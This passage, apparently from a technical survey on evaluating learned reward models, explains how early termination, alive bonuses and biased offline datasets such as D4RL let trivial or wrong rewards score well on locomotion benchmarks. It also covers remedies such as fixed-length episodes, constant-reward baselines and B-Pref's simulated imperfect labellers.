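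Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share their data. For example, several models fitted to the feeding comparisons of Tien and colleagues could all learn to reward moving the spoon past the mouth. A small distance between them would then show only that they share this error. New human rankings of trajectories that include such movements could reveal it, so the choice of trajectories matters as much as the coefficient.

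## How early termination and simple rewards distort locomotion tests

In Gym's Hopper, an agent can learn to stay upright from a trivial reward, one that contains no information about the task, because a fall ends the episode. If every step earns +1 whatever the robot does, the return is the number of steps before the fall, and the best policy stays up for all 1,000. A reward of −1 per step instead makes falling immediately the best policy.

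A robot that stands still earns 1,000 points, all from the alive bonus, and that is 26% of the Farama Foundation's threshold of 3,800. The robot looks like a partial success for the reward model when compared with an untrained policy that falls over within a few steps.

### The undetermined constant in Hopper

In Hopper, what the robot learns can depend on the constant c, which equal-length comparisons leave undetermined. The table gives the learned returns of three policies when the reward model equals the true reward plus c. The first policy falls after 20 steps without moving forward, the second stands still, and the third hops at 2 metres per second. The figures exclude the tiny control cost.

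| Constant c | Falls after 20 steps | Stands for 1,000 steps | Hops for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| −2 | −20 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| −4 | −60 | −3,000 | −1,000 |
| +100 | 2,020 | 101,000 | 103,000 |

All four reward models fit every comparison of equal-length segments equally well. With c = −4, falling is the best policy. With c = −2, hopping is still best, but a robot that can't hop yet does better by falling than by standing, so it may never learn to hop. With c = +100, hopping earns only 2% more reward than standing, so there is little incentive to try it.

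In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) effectively changed this constant by training a two-legged walker with an alive bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step in PyBullet, another physics simulator. They ran each setting ten times and scored the policies without the bonus. The default bonus of 1 did far better than the other two. Without a bonus, the robot fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step.

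Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima, meaning that training ended with a policy that small changes could not improve. A better policy may have existed, as in the row for c = +100. Training also got stuck on standing more easily when their policies set target joint angles instead of torques, because fixed targets hold the robot in a pose that earns the bonus. The experiment covers one robot and one training algorithm, TD3, so the best bonus size may differ for others.

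### A third of the expert's score without any demonstrations

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how well an agent performs when trained with a constant reward. They studied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than from the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. A common formula for this reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

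The team fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 on every step. Without demonstrations or reward learning, the agent scored around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score. This beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. A robot could earn 1,000 points by standing still for a full episode or by hopping for a while and then falling.

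The same formula can reward delay when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which an expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, where the episode ends. If an agent goes back from the midpoint to the start once before finishing, the best possible discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for each move to the midpoint, 0 for going back and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct trip only 1.78, so the agent gains by delaying. On simulated robot-arm tasks that call for speed, an agent with this reward failed completely despite 600 expert demonstrations.

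Another common reward formula, log D, is never positive, so it has the opposite bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with a negative reward and D fixed at 0.5 completed some simple tasks without demonstrations, because finishing the task stopped the negative rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning the reward for the state after an episode ends, a reward that most implementations had set to zero. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to end episodes or prolong them. The same idea would make the constant c harmless in preference learning. If the labelled trajectories continue to step 1,000 after a fall and the reward model also scores those extra steps, adding c to the reward at each step raises every trajectory's return by the same amount, 1,000c.

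### DERAIL's paired tests

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests for this problem, and an algorithm with a fixed bias cannot pass both. In each test, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave from the second state and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep going in the first test and leave as soon as it can in the second.

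The team ran each algorithm with 15 seeds. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third implementation did the reverse. On Hopper, where long episodes are good, the first two would have an advantage unrelated to what they learned from the expert.

An implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference method got erratic results on both tests, with some runs at expert level and others no better than random. It compared segments of equal length, and in these tasks all such segments have the same return. The labels therefore contained no information, and each run kept the random reward its network had started with. When that reward happened to have the right sign, the agent behaved perfectly. Someone who ran EarlyTerm+ once and got a perfect score could not have told whether the method had learned the reward or had started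 with the right sign by chance.

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, applies the argument to two classic control tasks. In CartPole, the episode ends when a balancing pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A reward learner can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. According to the documentation, Kostrikov and colleagues' correction removes the bias of particular algorithms but lets all algorithms exploit the information leaked by the termination rule equally well.

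### How much the end of an episode teaches

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues noted in an appendix to their paper that termination conditions encode information about the task even when the agent cannot observe the reward. They wanted the labels to be the agent's only guidance, so they eliminated variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced the termination rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the reward model had to learn from the labels. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent.

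This precaution makes their Hopper result stronger evidence of reward learning than a similar score on the standard task would be. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises the same concern that termination can reveal that longer episodes are better.

The termination rule can matter a great deal even without an alive bonus. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed the bonus during training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. TD3 and a version of it with memory both learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but neither learned when the episode continued after a fall. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of states the agent has to explore when falls end the episode. A reward model that captured only forward speed could therefore train a competent runner on the standard tasks but fail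 without the termination rule.

The termination rule also affects how agents move. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019), agents that received no termination signal rolled along the ground as Hopper and wiggled as Ant. These movements could be as fast as normal ones. The researchers had to add height terms to the reward to restore stable hopping and walking. An upright gait in the standard task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward favours one.

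A more recent experiment shows that the reward formula depends closely on the termination rule. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) trained Hopper in a continuing version of the task, where a fall does not end the learning problem. Soft actor-critic matched its usual performance only after the researchers removed the constant bonus and added a penalty for falling.

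The original formula works poorly in the continuing version because the robot loses little reward when it falls. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and the robot loses all of them if a fall ends the episode. In the continuing version, it misses the bonus for one step and then starts earning it again, so it loses only one point plus some speed. The researchers used penalties of 100 for Walker2d and 50 for Ant and Humanoid.

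### HalfCheetah's nearly linear reward

HalfCheetah avoids these problems because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to the reward is harmless and the agent learns nothing from a constant reward. HalfCheetah is therefore a better test of reward learning than Hopper, though it is an easy test.

McKinney and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah's true reward is almost linear in the reward model's inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in all their robot tasks are second-degree polynomials of the input features, so a simpler method than a neural network would have been enough if those were the only tasks. A full second-degree polynomial in HalfCheetah's 17 state variables and six torques has 300 coefficients. The true reward uses about seven of them, one for forward speed and one for each squared torque. Christiano and colleagues had also removed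 the torque penalty, which left little for the reward model to learn except forward speed.

Reward learning is easier still when the reward model gets the right inputs. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* notes that its robot tasks became much easier once the model received the observation as input, because the reward is linear in the change of the robot's horizontal position.

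Many real objectives have conditions that a linear function cannot express. Suppose a robot should run on an open track but slow down when a person is nearby. A linear reward gives speed the same weight in both situations, so it encourages running in both or in neither. A reward model needs at least a term that multiplies speed by the person's presence, and its training data must include people. Success on HalfCheetah gives no evidence that a reward model meets either requirement.

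Failure on HalfCheetah, on the other hand, is informative because the reward model has to learn little more than one number. McKinney and colleagues found that some learned rewards still could not train a new policy on this task. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network because they also wanted to teach behaviours with no simple formula, and their backflipping Hopper is better evidence that their method can do this than any of their running scores.

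### Two versions of Hopper

Results can depend on the task version even when the agent trains on the true reward. As described earlier, soft actor-critic solved Gym's Hopper but struggled with DeepMind's, and two algorithms that learn a model of the dynamics did well on Gym's version but earned no reward on DeepMind's. Early termination is an obvious possible cause, because only Gym's version has it.

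Voelcker and colleagues tested this explanation with a third version, Gym's Hopper without forced termination, and ran 30 seeds. Soft actor-critic and the model-based algorithm ALM earned about as much as they did with termination, but MBPO, the other model-based algorithm, struggled. Termination therefore could not explain most of the gap between the first two versions.

This appears to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose agents learned nothing without termination. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues had also removed the alive bonus, while Voelcker and colleagues describe changing only the termination rule. The bonus and the rule both discourage falling, so an agent may need only one of them. A learned reward might not include anything like the bonus, which would make the rule more important. The two teams also used different algorithms, which could explain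 part of the difference.

Several other features could be responsible for the gap. DeepMind's Hopper has an extra joint, and its reward is zero whenever the robot has fallen over. Since the episode continues, an unskilled agent can spend most of its time on the ground with no reward to learn from. Voelcker and colleagues did not test these features separately. Their settings came from work on Gym's version, but moderate tuning did not make the two model-based algorithms work on DeepMind's. Another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on that version.

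The versions also led to different conclusions about DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of distinct skills without any reward. In the original study, which used a Hopper with early termination, DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills. On DeepMind's Hopper, it learned to hold a different pose for each skill. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the missing termination rule, because static poses are the easiest behaviours to tell apart and the robot can lie down without ending the episode. However, they ran DIAYN only on DeepMind's version, so the extra joint and other differences may also have contributed.

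None of these agents had to learn a reward, but the usual reward-learning experiment depends on the same training algorithms. If changing the version of Hopper can reverse the ranking of two algorithms that train on the true reward, it can also reverse the ranking of two reward-learning methods.

### The case for keeping these tasks

The running tasks have advantages that more realistic ones often lack. *DeepMind Control Suite* has a standardised structure and interpretable rewards, and its tasks are easy to use and modify. Researchers can repeat an experiment with many seeds, compare the result with years of earlier work, and score every policy exactly against a known reward. Results from a physical robot with human labellers are harder to reproduce, and failures are harder to diagnose.

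Early termination is also a sensible engineering choice. According to the documentation of *imitation*, it speeds up training by removing steps on which the outcome is already certain, such as those after a pole has fallen. Someone who wants a walking robot has no reason to keep the agent from learning that falling is bad. Early termination becomes a problem when a researcher credits the reward model with what the agent learned from the termination rule.

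The same documentation allows variable-length episodes when the termination rule is trivial compared with the task. For example, a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls over gives little help in learning to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. The documentation still says researchers should disclose the rule prominently. Hopper fits this exception poorly because staying up is a large part of both the skill and the score.

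### Fixed lengths and constant baselines

The most direct way to stop the leak is to give every episode the same length. In Gymnasium, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false makes a Hopper episode run for 1,000 steps whether or not the robot falls. By default, the *imitation* library blocks preference-based and adversarial training on tasks with variable-length episodes. A related project, seals, provides modified MuJoCo tasks that remove such side channels and whose observations include everything needed to calculate the reward.

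A fixed episode length makes the task harder, and the labels must then cover posture if posture matters. Otherwise the robot may roll along the ground and correctly receive a high score. The training algorithm also has to treat the time limit correctly. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and set the next state's value to zero when an episode ends. That is correct when a fall ends the episode but wrong at step 1,000, when the robot could have kept running. Reda and colleagues found that including the next state's value at the time limit significantly improved results, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant. Without this correction, researchers could mistake a fault in the training algorithm for a fault in the learned reward.

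Constant-reward baselines are useful whether or not the researcher fixes the episode length. The researcher trains policies on constant rewards of +1, 0 and −1 per step, using the same algorithm, number of training steps and seeds as for the learned reward. The best of the three can serve as the reference policy in the normalised score described earlier, so a learned reward that does no better than the best constant scores zero or less.

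On HalfCheetah, beating a constant reward proves very little, so a linear reward model fitted to the same labels is a more demanding baseline. If the linear model trains as good a policy as the neural network does, results on this task are not evidence that the network adds anything.

### Testing on more than one version

Testing on both Gym's and DeepMind's versions would show whether a ranking depends on the details of one of them. An easier variation is to change the robot's starting pose. Reda and colleagues trained TD3 on the true reward in PyBullet, where the joints normally start within 0.1 radians of zero. They tested the policies from starting angles spread over a larger share of each joint's range, and compared them with policies trained from that wider range.

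| Robot | Share of joint range at the start | Return, trained on the usual starts | Return, trained on the wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper | 30% | 761 | 1,358 |
| Walker2D | 50% | 199 | 1,793 |

HalfCheetah hardly needed the wider training, probably because it settles into a similar stable position from almost any start. Walker2D lost nearly all of its learned performance. These policies were trained on the true reward, so a drop like this doesn't prove that a reward model is bad. A fair test of a learned reward would train new policies from the wider starts, some on the learned reward and some on the true one, and compare their performance. The wider starts would also require the reward model to score poses that its labelled clips may never have included.

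## Locomotion datasets on which a wrong reward still works

An agent trained on a fixed HalfCheetah dataset can run well even with a constant reward, from which an online agent learns nothing. This is possible because the dataset already contains running and offline algorithms stay close to their data.

In the offline version of the usual experiment, researchers delete the rewards from a dataset and keep the states and actions. They fit a reward model to labels on some of the recorded segments, then use it to fill in a reward for every step. They train a policy on the relabeled dataset with an offline algorithm and use the simulator only to score that policy.

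Because the agent can't explore, its value estimates for actions missing from the data may be badly wrong. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe two common remedies. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the policy only on recorded actions. Other algorithms, such as BCQ, keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. If an expert collected the data, both produce expert-like behaviour whatever the rewards are.

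### Zero and average rewards on D4RL

D4RL, released in 2020, is the most widely used collection of offline datasets. Its locomotion datasets are named after the robot and the skill of the policy that produced the data. "Random" data come from random actions, "medium" data from a partly trained policy, and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data come from many policies of different skill, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data.

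Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in a dataset with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained new policies. They tried four offline algorithms and published returns for AWR, averaged over three seeds. The table shows ten of their 17 datasets. In the maze2d datasets, a ball rolls to randomly chosen goals, and in flow-merge, the agent directs traffic joining a highway.

| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Average reward | Random policy | Degradation |
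|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | −285.8 | 4.6% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
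| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The original table labels the fifth column only "random". Its value is the same for every dataset of a given robot, so it is almost certainly the return of a policy that acts at random, not of one trained on random rewards.

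The degradation percentage measures how much the true reward matters:

degradation = 100% × max(J_true − J_best, 0) / (J_true − J_worst)

J_true is the return of the policy trained on the true reward. J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest returns among the other three columns. For maze2d-umaze, the percentage is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5) = 87%, so the best trivial reward loses most of the true reward's advantage over the worst one. For halfcheetah-medium, it is (4,096 − 3,984)/(4,096 + 286) = 2.5%. For hopper-medium, it is zero because training on the average reward produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

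Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets for their main experiments: the two mazes, flow-merge-random, halfcheetah-random, and kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen objects. They concluded that reward learning matters most when the data are random or cover many tasks, and designed new tasks of that kind, which the next section describes.

The degradation percentage depends on the training algorithm as well as the dataset. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR earned only 468 with the true reward, about a ninth of what it earned on data from a much weaker agent. Degradation there was 0% because AWR did badly with every reward. A stronger algorithm might have used the true reward to do better.

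### What AWR learns from a constant

AWR copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results than expected. The weight is exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return that followed the action, V is the average return from that state, and β controls how much the difference affects the weight. If every reward is zero, R and V are also zero and every action has a weight of 1, so AWR becomes behavioural cloning, which imitates the data.

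A non-zero constant has the same effect if all runs have the same length, but not if some end early. Suppose a dataset contains two Hopper runs from the same state, one that falls after 100 more steps and one that falls after 200. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, V is 150. With β = 50, the weights are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e¹ = 2.72, so AWR weights the longer run's actions about seven times as heavily. A reward of −1 per step would favour the shorter run by the same factor.

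The published returns fit this explanation. The average reward, which is almost certainly positive on Hopper because of the alive bonus, beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps, it did so on three of five, about what would be expected by chance.

### A learned reward that scores 113.7

Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from simulated comparisons. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Their best method scored 113.7 on halfcheetah-random, which makes the learned reward look clearly better than the true one.

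That score of 113.7 corresponds to a return of about 52 (−285.8 + 1.137 × 296.8), compared with 11 for the true reward. A HalfCheetah policy earns zero by standing still, and the same algorithm earned about 4,000 on other datasets. Both policies barely moved, and the difference between their returns is about 1% of what a moderately skilled policy earns. Using the interquartile mean of the same three runs lowers the score to 101.6, a return of about 16.

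The zero reward would score 80 on this scale, because avoiding the wasteful movements of a random policy is worth most of the 100 points. On hopper-medium, the average reward, which is a single constant, would score 104, while the five versions of reward learning scored between 89 and 94. A score of 94 there therefore doesn't show that the method recovered nearly all of the true reward. On maze2d-umaze, the best trivial reward would score 13 and the best learned reward scored 93.5, which is evidence of reward learning.

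### The survival instinct

Imitation explains why a policy trained on a wrong reward can match the policy that collected the data, but some policies trained on wrong rewards do much better than that. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to pessimism. Many offline algorithms treat anything the data don't cover as having low value, so the agent has an incentive to stay within the data for the rest of the episode. If bad runs in the data end early, the agent can stay within the data only by behaving well.

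Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid that contains a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recorded runs that touched the lava stop there, while other runs continue to a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The team trained PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that penalises state-action pairs more heavily the less often they appear in the data. It found the same route to the key with zero, random and negated rewards. Behavioural cloning failed because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a state where recorded runs stop.

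A simplified calculation shows how the agent can reach the key even when the reward is negated. Suppose recordings last at most 10 steps, the agent plans 20 steps ahead, and it assumes a reward of −1 for every step without data. The negated reward gives +1 for the lava and −1 for the key.

- Touching the lava at step 3 earns 1 and leaves 17 steps without data, for a total of −16.
- Wandering until the recording ends leaves 10 steps without data, for a total of −10.
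- Touching the key costs 1, and the agent can then stay there at no further cost, for a total of −1.

### The two conditions of the theorem

Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a wrong reward can perform nearly as well under the true reward as the best possible policy. They assume that the data cover the states and actions of the best policy and that two further conditions hold.

One condition is that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. It then approximately solves the problem of maximising return under whatever reward the data contain, while staying within the data. The team proves this for several algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI.

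The other is that the data have a positive bias, meaning that every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem also does well under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy satisfy this for any reward, because the only way to stay in the data is to act optimally. Data can also satisfy it if longer runs are better, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. In hopper-medium, for example, a run's score is almost proportional to its length.

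The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem explains how an algorithm can exploit a positive bias, but only experiments can show which datasets have one.

### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL and 15 simulated robot-arm datasets from another benchmark, Meta-World. They drew the random rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. Negated rewards are worse than uninformative because they penalise the robot for moving forward and, in Hopper and Walker2d, for staying up.

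The table shows D4RL's normalised scores, averaged over ten seeds, where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. ATAC is strongly pessimistic. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) has no explicit pessimism but is the usual choice in offline preference learning. The team removed the transitions in which the robot falls when using the wrong rewards, so the fourth column gives scores for the true reward with the same transitions removed.

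| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| hopper-medium | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 26.7 |
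| walker2d-medium | ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 68.1 |
| walker2d-medium | IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 | 68.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | ATAC | 51.2 | no falls | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium | IQL | 50.0 | no falls | 39.3 | 42.3 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | no falls | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | IQL | 94.8 | no falls | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 | 67.9 |
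| halfcheetah-expert | ATAC | 94.0 | no falls | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| halfcheetah-expert | IQL | 96.8 | no falls | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 92.9 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with any of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. With the negated reward, its policies stayed upright for 998 steps on average, compared with 808 under the true reward and 457 in the data. Imitation cannot explain this, since behavioural cloning scored only 53.

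HalfCheetah has no length bias. On halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-expert, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly reproduced the skill in the data, and using the true reward raised ATAC's score by at most about nine points. The reward mattered far more on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where the agent can choose between two ways of running. It also mattered for ATAC on hopper-medium-replay, where the data come from many policies and show several ways to stay upright.

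Whether a wrong reward works depends as much on the algorithm as on the dataset. On walker2d-medium, conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 81 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, while CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and 1.0 with zero. Halfcheetah-random is therefore a useful test of a learned reward with CQL but not with ATAC. CQL's 30.7 also shows that the data allow a much better policy than AWR found for Shin and colleagues, so their score of 100 was a low standard.

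### Falls and tuning

If the data include falls, a pessimistic agent could fall without leaving the data. Removing the falls gives the agent information about the task, because any fall then takes it outside the data. The removal changes little for ATAC, as the third and fourth columns show.

IQL's lower scores with zero reward may be due to removing the falls from the data rather than to losing the true reward. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored 61.0 with the true reward and the falls left in. With the falls removed, it scored 16.5 with zero reward and 6.1 with the true reward. Zero reward also beat the true reward under this condition in most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, seven of ten in total. Li and colleagues suggest that IQL becomes unstable without the signal that an episode has ended. Their results therefore don't show how IQL would do on a trivial reward with the falls left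 in, as they would be in most preference-learning studies.

For each dataset and each reward, the team also tried up to four degrees of pessimism, chose the one whose policies had the best true score, and ran ten new seeds with it. Someone without the true reward could not tune this way, so the wrong rewards might do worse in practice. Methods that learn rewards get the same advantage in studies that tune on the true score.

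### Robustness for users, a problem for tests

Li and colleagues see the effect mainly as a benefit. They call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. A hospital, for example, could train an agent on records of competent care without first collecting examples of harm. When they deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks, ordinary offline algorithms performed about as well as specialised ones on many tasks, but not on those where a robot has to circle.

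They also warn that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour, and relabelling the data won't easily fix it.

For anyone testing a reward model, the robustness is a problem, since a bad reward and a good one can produce the same score. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They measure a dataset's positive bias as

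J* / (J* − J_min),

where J* is the best achievable score and J_min is the lowest score from the zero, random and negated rewards. If J_min reaches J*, the bias is infinite. With ATAC and an expert's score of 100 as J*, the bias is 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert.

This measure uses the worst of the wrong rewards, which suits testing whether the data alone guarantee good behaviour. A learned reward, however, should have to beat the best wrong reward, which is the one the degradation percentage uses. For example, on hopper-medium-replay with ATAC, a learned reward that scored 75 would be far above the 48 from the negated reward but slightly below the 77 from random rewards.

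### Screening datasets before using them

Because of these findings, Choi and colleagues tested LiRE, their ranked-list method, on new datasets built from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite instead of on D4RL. Most came from the replay buffers of soft actor-critic agents, saved partway through training so that they contained both good and bad attempts. Before testing any reward-learning method, the team trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with the same three wrong rewards.

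The table shows success rates on four of the Meta-World tasks. The last two columns are for rewards learned from 500 simulated comparisons, one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and one with LiRE.

| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Bradley-Terry | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 67.2% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
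| Open a drawer | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Pull a lever | 98.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 95.7% |

On the first two tasks, the ordinary learned reward was no better than zero, partly because the reward models had too little training. With 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300, the Bradley-Terry reward reached 32.9% on the button task and LiRE reached 77.3%. A test on hopper-medium could easily have failed to show both the failure and the improvement.

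Locomotion tasks can pass the same screening. On Choi and colleagues' dataset for DeepMind's Hopper, policies trained with the true reward scored 158, and those trained with trivial rewards scored about 19. On Walker, the scores were 840 with the true reward and 190 to 234 with the trivial ones. DeepMind's episodes all have the same length, so the data have no length bias. The data also mix skill levels, so imitation alone doesn't score well.

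### Minari's new datasets

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes D4RL as still the default offline benchmark. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains with IQL on running tasks. Studies that train this way need their own trivial-reward baselines, because the IQL figures from Li and colleagues come from data without falls.

Minari is a library for creating and sharing datasets, maintained by the Farama Foundation. It hosts 338 datasets and stores the software versions and random seeds needed to regenerate them. It includes new versions of D4RL's maze, robot-hand and kitchen datasets. Its locomotion datasets are entirely new and contain data from soft actor-critic agents at three skill levels for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

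Scores on these Minari locomotion datasets are not comparable with D4RL scores, although both scales run from a random policy at 0 to an expert at 100. Minari's expert gets 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A policy that scored 100 on D4RL's HalfCheetah would score about 75 on Minari's. Younis and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each training run, which gives higher scores than the final checkpoint that many papers report.

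Their tests include no zero, constant or random rewards, but they do include behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards and so gives a rough idea of how an algorithm like AWR would perform with a zero reward.

| Datasets | Behavioural cloning | Best of the six algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| Hopper | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| Walker2d | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Point maze | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Ant maze | 47.0 | 72.8 |

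On the three running robots, the best algorithm beat imitation by at most 2.3 points on average, even with the true reward, so a learned reward has almost no room to show an advantage over imitation. The gap is more than 25 points on the mazes, so they are the more promising place to test a learned reward, as they were in D4RL.

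## Testing against what people want instead of the built-in reward

A learned reward passes the tests so far if it trains new policies from scratch, is close to the true reward and beats trivial rewards on a task where the reward matters. Passing them shows that the method has recovered the formula that produced its labels. Learning what a person wants is harder, because people don't judge clips by adding up a formula. They may care about how a robot moves as well as how fast it goes, or mark down a whole clip for one bad moment.

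If the built-in reward still scores the policy, replacing the simulated labeller with people only partly tests whether a method learns what people want. Suppose a rater prefers a slow, steady walk. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would train a slow policy, which would fail the usual test if the built-in reward favours speed.

### B-Pref's imperfect labellers

Most early simulated labellers always chose the segment with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, gave theirs some human faults. They considered real people ideal but too slow for a benchmark, and nobody can look up a person's own reward function to score the result. Their labeller handles each pair of segments in four steps:

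1. If neither segment's true return reaches a set threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the two returns are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a segment at random under the Bradley-Terry model, with both returns multiplied by β.
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of its choice.

The returns in the third step are weighted sums, Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where H is the segment's length. With γ below 1, later steps count for more, as they might for someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. The labeller always picks the segment with the higher return when β is very large, and picks at random when β = 0.

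| Labeller | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β very large, γ = 1, ε = 0 | never wrong |
| Noisy | β = 1 | often wrong on close pairs |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | wrong on 10% of all pairs |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | judges mainly by the end of the clip |
| Skipping | skip threshold above 0 | gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Tying | tie threshold above 0 | calls similar clips equal |

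The noisy labeller rarely errs when the returns are far apart, but the mistaken labeller gets one pair in ten wrong even when the difference is obvious. The short-sighted labeller puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. *RIME* (2024) reuses some of these labellers and sets the tie threshold at a tenth of the current policy's average return over a segment, so the threshold rises as the policy improves.

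Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, even if the labeller skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken labellers. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes training less confident in each label, did not help.

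On Quadruped, skips and ties produced better policies than the oracle's answers did. This may be because the oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the loss then pushes their predicted returns apart.

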